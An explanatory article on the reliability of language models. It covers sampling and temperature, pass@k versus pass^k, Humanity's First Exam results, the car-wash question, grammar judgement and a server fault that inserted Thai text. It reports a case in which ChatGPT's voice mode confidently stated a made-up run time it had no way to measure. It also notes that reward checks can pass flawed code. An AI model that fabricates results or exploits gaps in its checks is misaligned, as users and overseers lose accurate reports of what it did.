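# Why capable AI systems still make small mistakes, and what the mistakes say about their reliability

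## What is a small failure, and how is reliability measured?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to produce its own text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which many programmers also use to write code. The best models solve math problems that professional researchers work on. They also have small failures, which are errors on a detail or an easy task that a competent person would rarely get wrong.

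In a widely shared case from February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to his post and cites a later test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. The wrong answers read well, as in one sample from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) that recommends walking as faster and more convenient, then adds a numbered list of reasons.

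Code has its own version of the problem. Suppose that a programmer asks a model for a Python function that averages a list of numbers, and gets this:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

For the list 2, 4, 6, the function returns 4. For an empty list, it divides zero by zero, and the program stops with an error. Nobody notices the bug until the data contains an empty list.

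Deciding which questions are easy is partly a matter of judgement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind test made of elementary questions, started only from questions that were simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. In a poll of 10,000 people reported in Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only 71.5% got the car-wash question right, though they had just two buttons and no time to think.

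### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The model's designers choose how to split text into tokens. For the early code-writing model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues added special tokens for runs of blank space, which let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021).

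The model uses the text so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" should make "deserved" probable and "grapes" very improbable. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities (researchers call this sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws.

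Li and colleagues measured such probabilities for the car-wash question in seven models that anyone can download. They ended the prompt right before the answer and compared the probability of "walk" with that of "drive". In six of the models, "walk" was more probable on all six wordings of the question, by average margins of 2.2 to 13.8 on a logarithmic scale. Those margins correspond to odds of about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1 for walking.

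Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. In effect, the software divides the log-odds by the temperature before it draws a token. For the model at 9 to 1, counting only those two words, "drive" comes up about one time in ten at temperature 1. At 0.7, the log-odds rise from 2.2 to about 3.1, and "drive" comes up about one time in 24. At 2, it comes up one time in four. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in principle removes chance. At any higher setting, two people can ask the same model the same question and get opposite answers.

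The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It outputs a probability for each possible token, and a separate program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual token slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on people's choices between competing answers.

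Another training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has grown in importance since late 2024. The model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. The check might compare a number with the known solution or run tests on code. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, credits most of the progress of 2025 to longer runs of this training. The reward can only reflect what the check covers, so the averaging function above would earn the full reward if none of the tests used an empty list.

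Models with this training typically write out working before the final answer. This test-time reasoning can help because every token already written becomes input for the next one. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports an example using the car-wash question and a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given only the question, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs. Telling it to act as an expert adviser changed nothing by itself, but when Jo also told it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it answered correctly in 17 of 20 runs. In all 17, the line about the task was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about getting the person there. This is a small pilot on one question, but the match between the task line and the answer is what one would expect if the written working steers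 what follows. Consistent with this, Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* that the models that failed were typically small or had the "thinking" setting switched off.

### Capability, reliability and brittleness

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how consistently it does it across repeated runs and small changes. Kelly and colleagues describe capability as a ceiling and reliability as a floor, and argue that most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) measure capability.

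*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. It measures whether a system behaves the same way in repeated runs (consistency), whether it keeps working when conditions change (robustness), whether users can predict its failures from its stated confidence (predictability), and how much damage its failures do (safety). The paper treats all four as separate from capability, so a weak system can be highly reliable at the few things it does and a more capable one can be unreliable.

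Brittleness, the opposite of robustness, is the tendency to fail when the input or conditions change slightly. To measure robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues divide a model's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, and cap the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.9. Because the ratio compares averages, it can miss changes on individual tasks. If a model fails five tasks it used to pass and passes five it used to fail, it still scores 1, even though ten of its answers depended on the wording.

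### Random, systematic and sensitive errors

A *random* error occurs on some attempts at an item but not on others. A *systematic* error occurs on every attempt at the same item. A *sensitive* error appears after a change that leaves the correct answer the same.

The odds from Li and colleagues show that there is no sharp line between random and systematic errors. When "walk" leads by 9 to 1, the mistake is a random error that appears in most runs, but at a million to 1 it is systematic for every practical purpose. In Jo's runs, the bare question failed 20 times out of 20, which looks systematic, though that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. When Jo added some facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, 6 of 20 runs succeeded, so the error had become random. Jo chose a temperature of 0.7 because at 0 each prompt would have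 tended to succeed every time or fail every time. How random a model's errors look therefore depends partly on temperature, a setting that most users never see.

A school problem quoted in The Yale Review illustrates a sensitive error. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 190. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small doesn't change the total, but researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

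A good test also includes changes that *should* alter the answer. Li and colleagues point out that a person who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model that recommends driving in both cases gets the original question right, but its answer does not depend on whether the car needs to be at the car wash. A score based only on the original question would not reveal this.

### Counting successes: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

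Researchers summarise repeated attempts with three numbers. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If a model has probability p of solving a task, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

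and the score on a whole test is the average over its tasks.

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. It suits work in which good attempts can be sorted from bad, as when a programmer can run tests and discard the programs that fail. Chen and colleagues used it to test Codex on 164 small programming problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed that problem's tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one correct program for 70.2%.

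*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure reliability in tasks such as flight booking, where each failure affects a customer. In its test, an agent, a model that acts through software tools, handles requests from a simulated shopper or air passenger. A run succeeds only if the company's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything necessary. Pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same request all get the right outcome.

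Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With nine successes in ten runs, there are 210 ways to pick four runs, and 126 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 60%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fourth power gives 66%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

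Two imaginary models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A is right 95% of the time on each task. Model B is always right on 95 tasks and always wrong on the other five.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 95% | 95% |
| pass@4 | 99.999% | 95% |
| pass^4 | 81% | 95% |
| pass^8 | 66% | 95% |

Each model makes about 20 errors over four rounds of the test. B makes all of its errors on the same five tasks, while A's are spread over 18 or 19 tasks, each of which counts as a failure under pass^4.

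A user of A can get more reliable answers by repeating each question. If they ask three times and take the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least two runs are wrong, which happens about 0.7% of the time if the runs are independent. Disagreement between runs also warns the user of a possible error. Repetition doesn't help with B and can mislead, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time and the agreement looks like confirmation. Once somebody has found the five tasks B gets wrong, they can send those to a person or another tool and use the model for the rest. That works only while the same tasks keep coming back. A new task may be a sixth that B gets wrong, and asking again won't reveal it.

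Rabanser and colleagues stress that a single accuracy figure hides all of this. Their consistency measure, which averages (2p − 1)² across tasks, does separate the two models, giving A 0.81 and B a perfect 1. But B also gets full marks on the five tasks it gets wrong, because it fails them every time. This measure captures only consistency, whereas pass^k requires a model to be both consistent and right.

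Real models fall somewhere between A and B. On the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of passing each task, and about 61% if it always passed some tasks and always failed the others. So it must have passed some tasks nearly every time and many others only some of the time.

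Pass^k on fixed questions still misses sensitive errors, because a model might be right every time on one wording of a question but wrong on another. Kelly and colleagues therefore group their questions into families of four close variants and apply pass^k to the family, so a model must succeed on the variants as well as on repeated runs.

### Jagged intelligence

Anyone who relies on a model like B wants to predict which tasks it will fail. This is often possible with a human colleague, because someone who can do hard algebra can nearly always count. Language models break this pattern by doing very well on some tasks and oddly badly on others that look easier, which Karpathy named *jagged intelligence* in July 2024. A repost of his message, *Jagged Intelligence*, includes his examples of a model that misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger and another that counted only two r's in "barrier".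 The trouble for users, as The Indian Express quotes him, is that "it's not always obvious which is which".

The image of a jagged edge predates the term "jagged intelligence." Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in a September 2023 working paper, which a journal published in March 2026. They gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4 and compared them with colleagues without it. The consultants with GPT-4 were more productive on tasks within the model's abilities. On tasks beyond those abilities, MIT Sloan reports, using it lowered performance by an average of 19 percentage points. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, pointed Karpathy to the paper in a reply to his post. In *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a contributor to a mailing list on word origins concludes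 that the paper probably inspired Karpathy, though the reply shows only that the paper came first.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and so are that study's findings about what a model can and cannot do. The idea has lasted, and it describes B well but not A, which is equally good at all 100 tasks and still gets one answer in 20 wrong.

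## How often do the best models fail at easy tasks?

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026, with a live leaderboard on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions. The new exam has 544 elementary prompts, some with an image. The best models answer about 97% or 98% of them correctly on a single try, but they do noticeably worse when they must get every version of a question right on every attempt.

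### How the researchers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues first built a pilot set of 500 prompts from failures that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models were released, public lists of failures, and questions from elementary reasoning exams. Many of these prompts tested several skills at once, so a wrong answer didn't show which skill had failed. They therefore split the pilot set into 23 narrower skills, such as simple arithmetic, manipulating symbols by rule and following a strict formatting instruction, and wrote new questions for each.

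The researchers called each new question a seed. A seed had to be simple, relatable and embarrassing to get wrong, and at least one of five models had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four tries. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers ran this filter in May and June 2026 and were left with 321 seeds. They used 136 of these in the exam, covering 20 of the 23 skills.

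According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each seed question belongs to a family of four, with three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, as a check that the questions are easy.

One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many foreground mugs have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Models from several companies fail both. The neon sign is a slightly odd fit for an exam meant to test one skill at a time, since a model has to find five words, count to the third letter in each, and name five colours. A model that got each word right 99% of the time would still get the whole list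 wrong about one time in 20.

### What the models scored

The researchers tested 18 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran every prompt six times, without web search, code or a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text). The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

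That standard is strict enough that one wrong answer in 24 lowers a family's estimate from 100% to 33%. Each family has four prompts, and each prompt is run six times. If one run of a prompt is wrong, only five of the 15 ways to pick four of its runs avoid the mistake. A second mistake on the same prompt lowers the estimate to 7%.

The top five models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, and each solved every family at least once in four attempts (a family pass@4 of 100%). Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored only 18.6%, even though it solved nearly every family at least once.

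Astra got 2.2% of the exam's individual questions wrong, which is the error rate that applies to someone who asks it one of those questions. It fell 7.6 points short of a perfect score when one wrong answer could fail a whole family of questions. Faisal's claim that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time confuses these two rates.

If Astra had a 97.8% chance of success on every prompt, like the imaginary Model A, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. The same calculation for the top five models gives between 52% and 72%, far below the 85.8% they actually averaged. So their errors must all fall in a small number of families. In that respect they are more like Model B, which fails the same five tasks every time, although these models solved every family at least once.

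Small differences in the ranking deserve less attention. To estimate the uncertainty in the scores, the researchers drew 136 families at random from the exam, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores, repeating the process 10,000 times. They drew whole families because the prompts within a family resemble one another, so 544 prompts carry less information than 544 unrelated questions would. With only 136 families, chance in the choice of questions could move Carbon's score by as much as six or seven points in either direction, so its lead of about seven points over Fable might disappear in a new set of questions. Scores for single skills are even less certain, because general arithmetic has three families and causal reasoning has two.

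### Most of the errors involve pictures

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. These include misjudging a position, direction or path, in 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects, in another 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

The mix of questions explains part of this. The exam has 316 prompts with images, in 79 families, and 228 text-only prompts, in 57 families, so images would produce 58% of the errors even if models handled both kinds equally well. Adjusting for the mix, models failed on prompts with images about twice as often as on text-only prompts, or somewhat more if some of the remaining errors came from image prompts. Images are a real weakness, but text-only prompts account for up to 27% of the wrong answers.

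Kelly and colleagues found that extra test-time reasoning improved results far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. A plausible reason is that written reasoning builds on what the model has already taken from the picture. To remove every third letter from a word, a model can write out the letters, number them and cross some out, and each step gives it something correct to work from. But if it is counting steaming mugs in a photograph and mistakes one for a mug without steam, writing out the count carefully still gives the wrong total. A "thinking" mode is therefore likely to help more with a word puzzle than with a photograph.

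### Why these are not everyday error rates

The seeds are in the exam because a model failed them, which greatly affects what the scores mean.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 easy questions, models make a mistake once in 1,000 tries on 9,900 of them and once in five tries on the other 100. On a question picked at random, they are wrong 0.3% of the time. The exam's filter, with five models and four tries each, keeps every question that produces at least one error in the 20 tries. Nearly all of the 100 error-prone questions remain, along with about 196 of the others, each kept because of one chance error. On the remaining questions, models are wrong 6.8% of the time, more than 20 times the rate in the original pool.

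The real inflation could be larger or smaller, because nobody knows what pool of easy questions the seeds came from. Even so, an ordinary user who asks ordinary easy questions should see fewer errors than the exam found, at least for single questions with clear answers.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) draws a distinction that software engineers have long made between testing to discover faults and testing to assess reliability. A tester looking for faults should test where the system seems likely to break, while a tester assessing reliability should sample the work that users will actually give it. The representative sample may reveal fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence about reliability in use. Humanity's First Exam was built to find faults but describes its results in terms of reliability. According to Zhao, a benchmark can still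 contribute to an estimate of reliability if its questions match the intended use, or if there is a good argument connecting the two. A company that wants a model to count items in warehouse photographs could make that argument for the exam's counting questions, but a company that wants one to summarise contracts could not.

The filter also complicates comparisons over time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the last six months. That may well be true, but questions were included only if a model available in May or June got them wrong. Some qualified because a model happened to fail on a single try, so even the same five models would probably do better if retested. Newer models also have an advantage because nobody selected the questions based on these models' mistakes. The exam's next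 edition may have the same bias, because Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

Google's role also deserves scrutiny, because it wrote the exam, chose the panel and tested its own models alongside its competitors'. Two OpenAI models still scored higher than the best Gemini model on pass@1. The make-up of the panel could have helped OpenAI slightly. Two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so a question that only Gemini models tend to fail had eight chances to be included, compared with four for a question that only GPT models tend to fail. The scores don't show how much this affected the ranking.

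People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the top five models, even though the selection process favoured people by keeping questions that most raters got right and at least one model got wrong. A person who miscounts some mugs can usually find the mistake by looking again, which a single attempt doesn't measure. Still, the scores make it hard to describe the exam's 544 questions as tasks that every adult gets right and the best AI gets wrong. It is more defensible to say that the best models now make few mistakes on such questions, and that those mistakes can still surprise a user who has just watched the same model solve a much harder problem.

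### The car wash and the clock

Models did much worse than people on the car-wash question. In Opper's February test, 42 of 53 models wrongly recommended walking on a single run, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The other 11, or 21%, got it right, compared with 71.5% of people in Opper's poll. Only five models were right every time in repeated runs, so at least six of those 11 also gave a wrong answer at some point. A buyer who tried each model once would have overestimated the reliability of more than half of the 11.

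The 21% figure comes from testing models that ranged from strong to weak on one question, which became famous because models failed it. It is weak evidence of how often any particular model fails at common sense. The figure is also from February, and the question has since become much less useful as a test. Web text used to train new models will include articles that contain both the question and the answer, so a model that now recommends driving may have learned the answer to this particular question. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions to avoid this problem, and they keep 432 of the 544 prompts private.

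Reading an analogue clock is a better example of a persistent weakness, because the skill can be tested with many different questions. On the ClockBench test, the top model was right 50.1% of the time and people were right 90.1%. R&D World takes these figures from the 2026 AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The same report also covers a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

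The 40-point gap is much wider than any at the top of Humanity's First Exam, and it reflects a different kind of problem. The leading models on the exam could solve every family but didn't always do so, whereas a model that misreads half of all clocks has a problem with capability first, and only then with consistency. The clock figures predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, so they don't show how well those models read clocks.

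Another failure to tell the time had a simpler cause. A TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his mile run, stopped it a few seconds later, and got a confident "10 minutes and 12 seconds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a known issue and explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Without one, the model couldn't have worked out the right time by reasoning, but it should have told the user that it couldn't time the run instead of making up a number. Adding a timer would fix this case, but it wouldn't stop the model from making up answers when it lacks some other tool.

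### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent errors are mistakes by the people who wrote the test. If the answer key is wrong, the tester marks the model's correct answer wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate of reliability can only be as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it. A wrong answer key is a problem with the reference answers, and the exam's filter is a problem with the inputs.

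FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answers in full. FutureHouse used both AI and human reviewers, so its figure is also an estimate. It has since released a smaller set of questions it has vetted.

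The share of wrong answer keys should be far below 29% in a test about coffee mugs, since almost anyone can check the answers. But even a few wrong keys matter once models are nearly perfect. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and ten of the keys are wrong. A model that makes 100 real mistakes will appear to make about 110, which hardly changes its score, but a model that makes only ten will appear to make about 20, and half of those will be errors in the key. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a model that gives the right answer every time will be marked wrong every time, which looks exactly like a systematic error.

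The same arithmetic applies to Humanity's First Exam, where ten bad answer keys in ten different families could explain almost all of Astra's shortfall on family pass^4. This is unlikely because at least three of four raters agreed with the key on every seed, and the top five models solved every family at least once. If solving a family means getting all four of its prompts right at least once, a clearly wrong key should have prevented that. Ambiguous questions could still have got through, such as one about a mug with so little steam that people disagree about whether there is any. Outsiders can check the 112 public prompts for such questions, but they have to trust Google on the other 432.

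## What grammatical and language errors do models make?

Plain grammatical errors are rare in the English that language models write, and probably rarer than in most people's writing. *Who Wrote This?* (2024) used GPT-4o to correct the grammar of news texts and creative writing, some written by people and some by four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30 edits, while the models' texts needed 10 at most and often almost none. The paper uses this gap to detect machine-written text.

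Those models are old, but newer ones are unlikely to write worse English. A bigger weakness is that GPT-4o did the counting. It may have "corrected" human sentences that broke no rule but differed from its own style, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, models don't often make grammatical mistakes in English. The remaining errors are mostly in harder constructions and in languages with little training text. Models are also much worse at judging other people's sentences than at writing their own.

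### Long-distance agreement and less common languages

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table." The verb should be "is", because its subject is "key". People often make this mistake when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb, so the text that models learn from contains it.

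To test for errors like this, researchers write minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature, and check whether a model gives the correct one a higher probability. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains 128,321 such pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement with the subject in number, person or gender. The test is fairly easy in European languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that models with only 125 million weights, tiny by current standards, average 95.8% on those pairs. But on some Japanese constructions that link distant parts of a sentence, models tested in 2023 scored as low as 17%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

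The broadest evidence on current models comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS. More than 50 models translated 100 English sentences into 29 other languages and back, and three smaller models scored how much of the meaning survived. On a sample of 300 translations, the smaller models' average scores correlated fairly well (0.78) with those of professional human annotators.

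Translation quality closely followed the amount of text available in each language. It had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. English makes up 41% of those pages, and Fijian about 0.0001%. Each similar step up in quality therefore takes roughly ten times as much text. The gap between languages is narrowing as companies release new models, which suggests that thin training data does not set a fixed limit on quality.

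Many familiar translation problems have nearly disappeared. Burkert and colleagues looked for sentences that would still trouble leading models and found that numbers, dates and idioms were mostly preserved in translation to another language and back. The models most consistently failed to preserve who did what. If a passage mentions two women and the reader can tell which one "she" refers to only by common sense, the translation tends to keep the events but lose the link between each action and the person who performed it. The resulting English can be grammatical, so a reader who sees only the translation has no reason to suspect an error.

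### Writing a sentence and judging one

A model that writes correct sentences may still miss errors in sentences it is asked to check. The second part of M-GATE tests this in 30 languages, including English. Three linguists per language wrote sentences whose correctness depends on a difficult rule, and each model had to say whether a sentence contained a grammar or spelling issue. One Finnish example, meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", uses *Thaimaaseen* instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. Three of five models in a preliminary panel accepted the sentence.

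Half of the test sentences contained errors. The researchers scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing. The best model scored 0.36, which on a balanced test like this one means it judged at most about 68% of the sentences correctly. Most models did little better than chance, and they missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences.

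These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because a sentence qualified only if at least two of the five panel models misjudged it, and the researchers then kept the hardest ones. But the panel left out the companies' flagship models, and Burkert and colleagues found that the choice of panel hardly affected the scores of Google's and OpenAI's models. The leading models struggled because the sentences were hard in general, not because the sentences were selected for those particular models' mistakes. We also can't use the scores to tell whether a model knows one language better than another, since each language was tested with different sentences.

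Judging grammar can be harder for a model than writing grammatically. To write, a model needs only a probable next token at each step, and the correct form is usually the most probable one. It can also avoid difficult constructions. When judging, it has to find any fault in someone else's construction and turn that into a yes or no. Mistakes that many people make are harder to catch because they appear often in the training text.

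Written reasoning can even interfere with judging grammar. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked to compare two sentences typically begin by paraphrasing them, and that the paraphrase often hides the feature that matters. One pair is "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes." The first is acceptable and the second is not, because the position of "only" determines whether "ever" is allowed. A paraphrase that moves or drops "only" loses this difference. In M-GATE, turning on reasoning reliably improved translation, but it helped less with finding errors and made some models worse at finding them.

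### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Linguists have argued about what such failures show about a model's knowledge of grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models from 2022 and early 2023 whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times.

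The models correctly judged whether sentences were grammatical between 56% and 59% of the time. They answered yes in 75% of cases, so they did well on grammatical sentences and badly on ungrammatical ones. When given a sentence again, they changed their answer about one time in five. Taking each model's most frequent answer raised the share of yes answers to 85%, which suggests that the errors were largely systematic, like those of Model B. Eighty native speakers who judged the same material did far better on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers improved with repetition.

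Dentella and colleagues accept that models write largely grammatical text. But they argue that people who know a rule can also recognise when somebody breaks it, so a model that can't do this doesn't know the language the way people do.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar, because the model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means and report its judgement truthfully. They turned the same material into minimal pairs and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences in each pair. By this measure, the models were right nearly every time on all but one type of sentence.

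The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. One example is "The cake that the baker who the critic praised was delicious", which lacks a verb for the baker. People scored 47.1% on these sentences, slightly worse than guessing, so the models' difficulty with them isn't evidence of an unusual weakness.

In their reply, Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marked some sentences as ungrammatical because they used "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers accept. It also marked sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, though 43% of participants accepted them. The people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but the oldest model. The two older models still scored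 near chance overall, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants.

Leivada, one of the critics, and others objected that people don't need a second sentence for comparison. If probability reflected grammar, they argued, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such cut-off should exist. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anybody is to express its message, and on whether the writer makes an error in doing so. If ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors that could occur, then for a sentence with one error, approximately,

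P(correct sentence) = P(message) × (1 − ε)

P(faulty sentence) = P(message) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

Both sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so its probability cancels out, and the faulty sentence is ε / K times as probable as the correct one. If ε is one in 1,000 and K is 10, the faulty version is 10,000 times less probable. The message doesn't cancel out between unrelated sentences, so if one message is a million times more common than another, its faulty version is still 100 times more probable than the correct version of the rarer message. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people seldom write about several moons. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported the paper's predictions.

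This is a good answer to the objection about cut-offs, but the poor judgements still matter, because somebody who asks a chatbot to proofread a contract gets its judgement and never sees the probabilities. The probabilities are better evidence about what the model has learned and how it is likely to write.

Wang and colleagues found that the models contain more information about grammar than their sentence probabilities reflect. They trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary English sentences from scrambled ones, using only the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. They then tested the classifier on real grammatical errors, including errors in other languages. Given one grammatical and one ungrammatical Swedish sentence at random, the probabilities from Google's Gemma-2-9B ranked them correctly 66% of the time. The classifier did so 83% of the time despite training only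 on English, though that is still far from a clean separation.

### What newer models have changed

A follow-up by the critics found large gains within a few months. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 in September 2023 on 40 of the sentences. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It scored 93.5% on grammatical sentences, which implies about 67% on ungrammatical ones. It also changed its answers slightly more often than people did, 12.5% of the time against 9.6%. The earlier results were online by then, so GPT-4 may have seen the test material in training.

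Models no longer score as low, but they still tend to accept faulty sentences, including in M-GATE, which used models and sentences from 2026. In the original experiment, a model accepted a sentence by answering yes, whereas M-GATE's question is whether there are any issues, so a model accepts a sentence by answering no. A simple preference for the word "yes" therefore can't explain both results. The two tests differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but a model's approval of a difficult sentence is still weaker evidence that the sentence is correct than the model's fluency suggests.

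### Mixed languages in written reasoning

Some language errors have little to do with grammar. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, mixed languages in the reasoning it wrote before its answers. DeepSeek had trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

Suppose a model trained this way solves a problem twice, once entirely in English and once switching to Chinese halfway, and gets the right number both times. An automatic check of the final answer gives both attempts the same reward, so training does nothing to discourage the switch. If the mixed attempts happen to succeed a little more often, training makes mixing more common. The developer can add a reward for staying in one language, but then the model is no longer learning only to get the answer right.

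Chinese words in the middle of an English calculation make the working harder for people to check, but they don't show that the model has lost track of the problem.

### How a server fault put Thai words into English answers

The software that runs a model can also introduce errors that the model would rarely make on its own. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors into code.

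Normally, the software starts with the most probable next token and adds less probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. It then draws from those tokens. In the middle of an English sentence, the Thai word for "hello" is so improbable that the software should discard it before the draw.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits the context. A Thai word could therefore remain among the candidate tokens, and the model sometimes selected it. Such errors can do more harm in code, where one stray symbol can stop a program from running, than in prose, where a reader can skip a stray word.

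The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Claude Sonnet 4 for about eight, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Customers who used the same models through other companies' platforms did not see it. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters.

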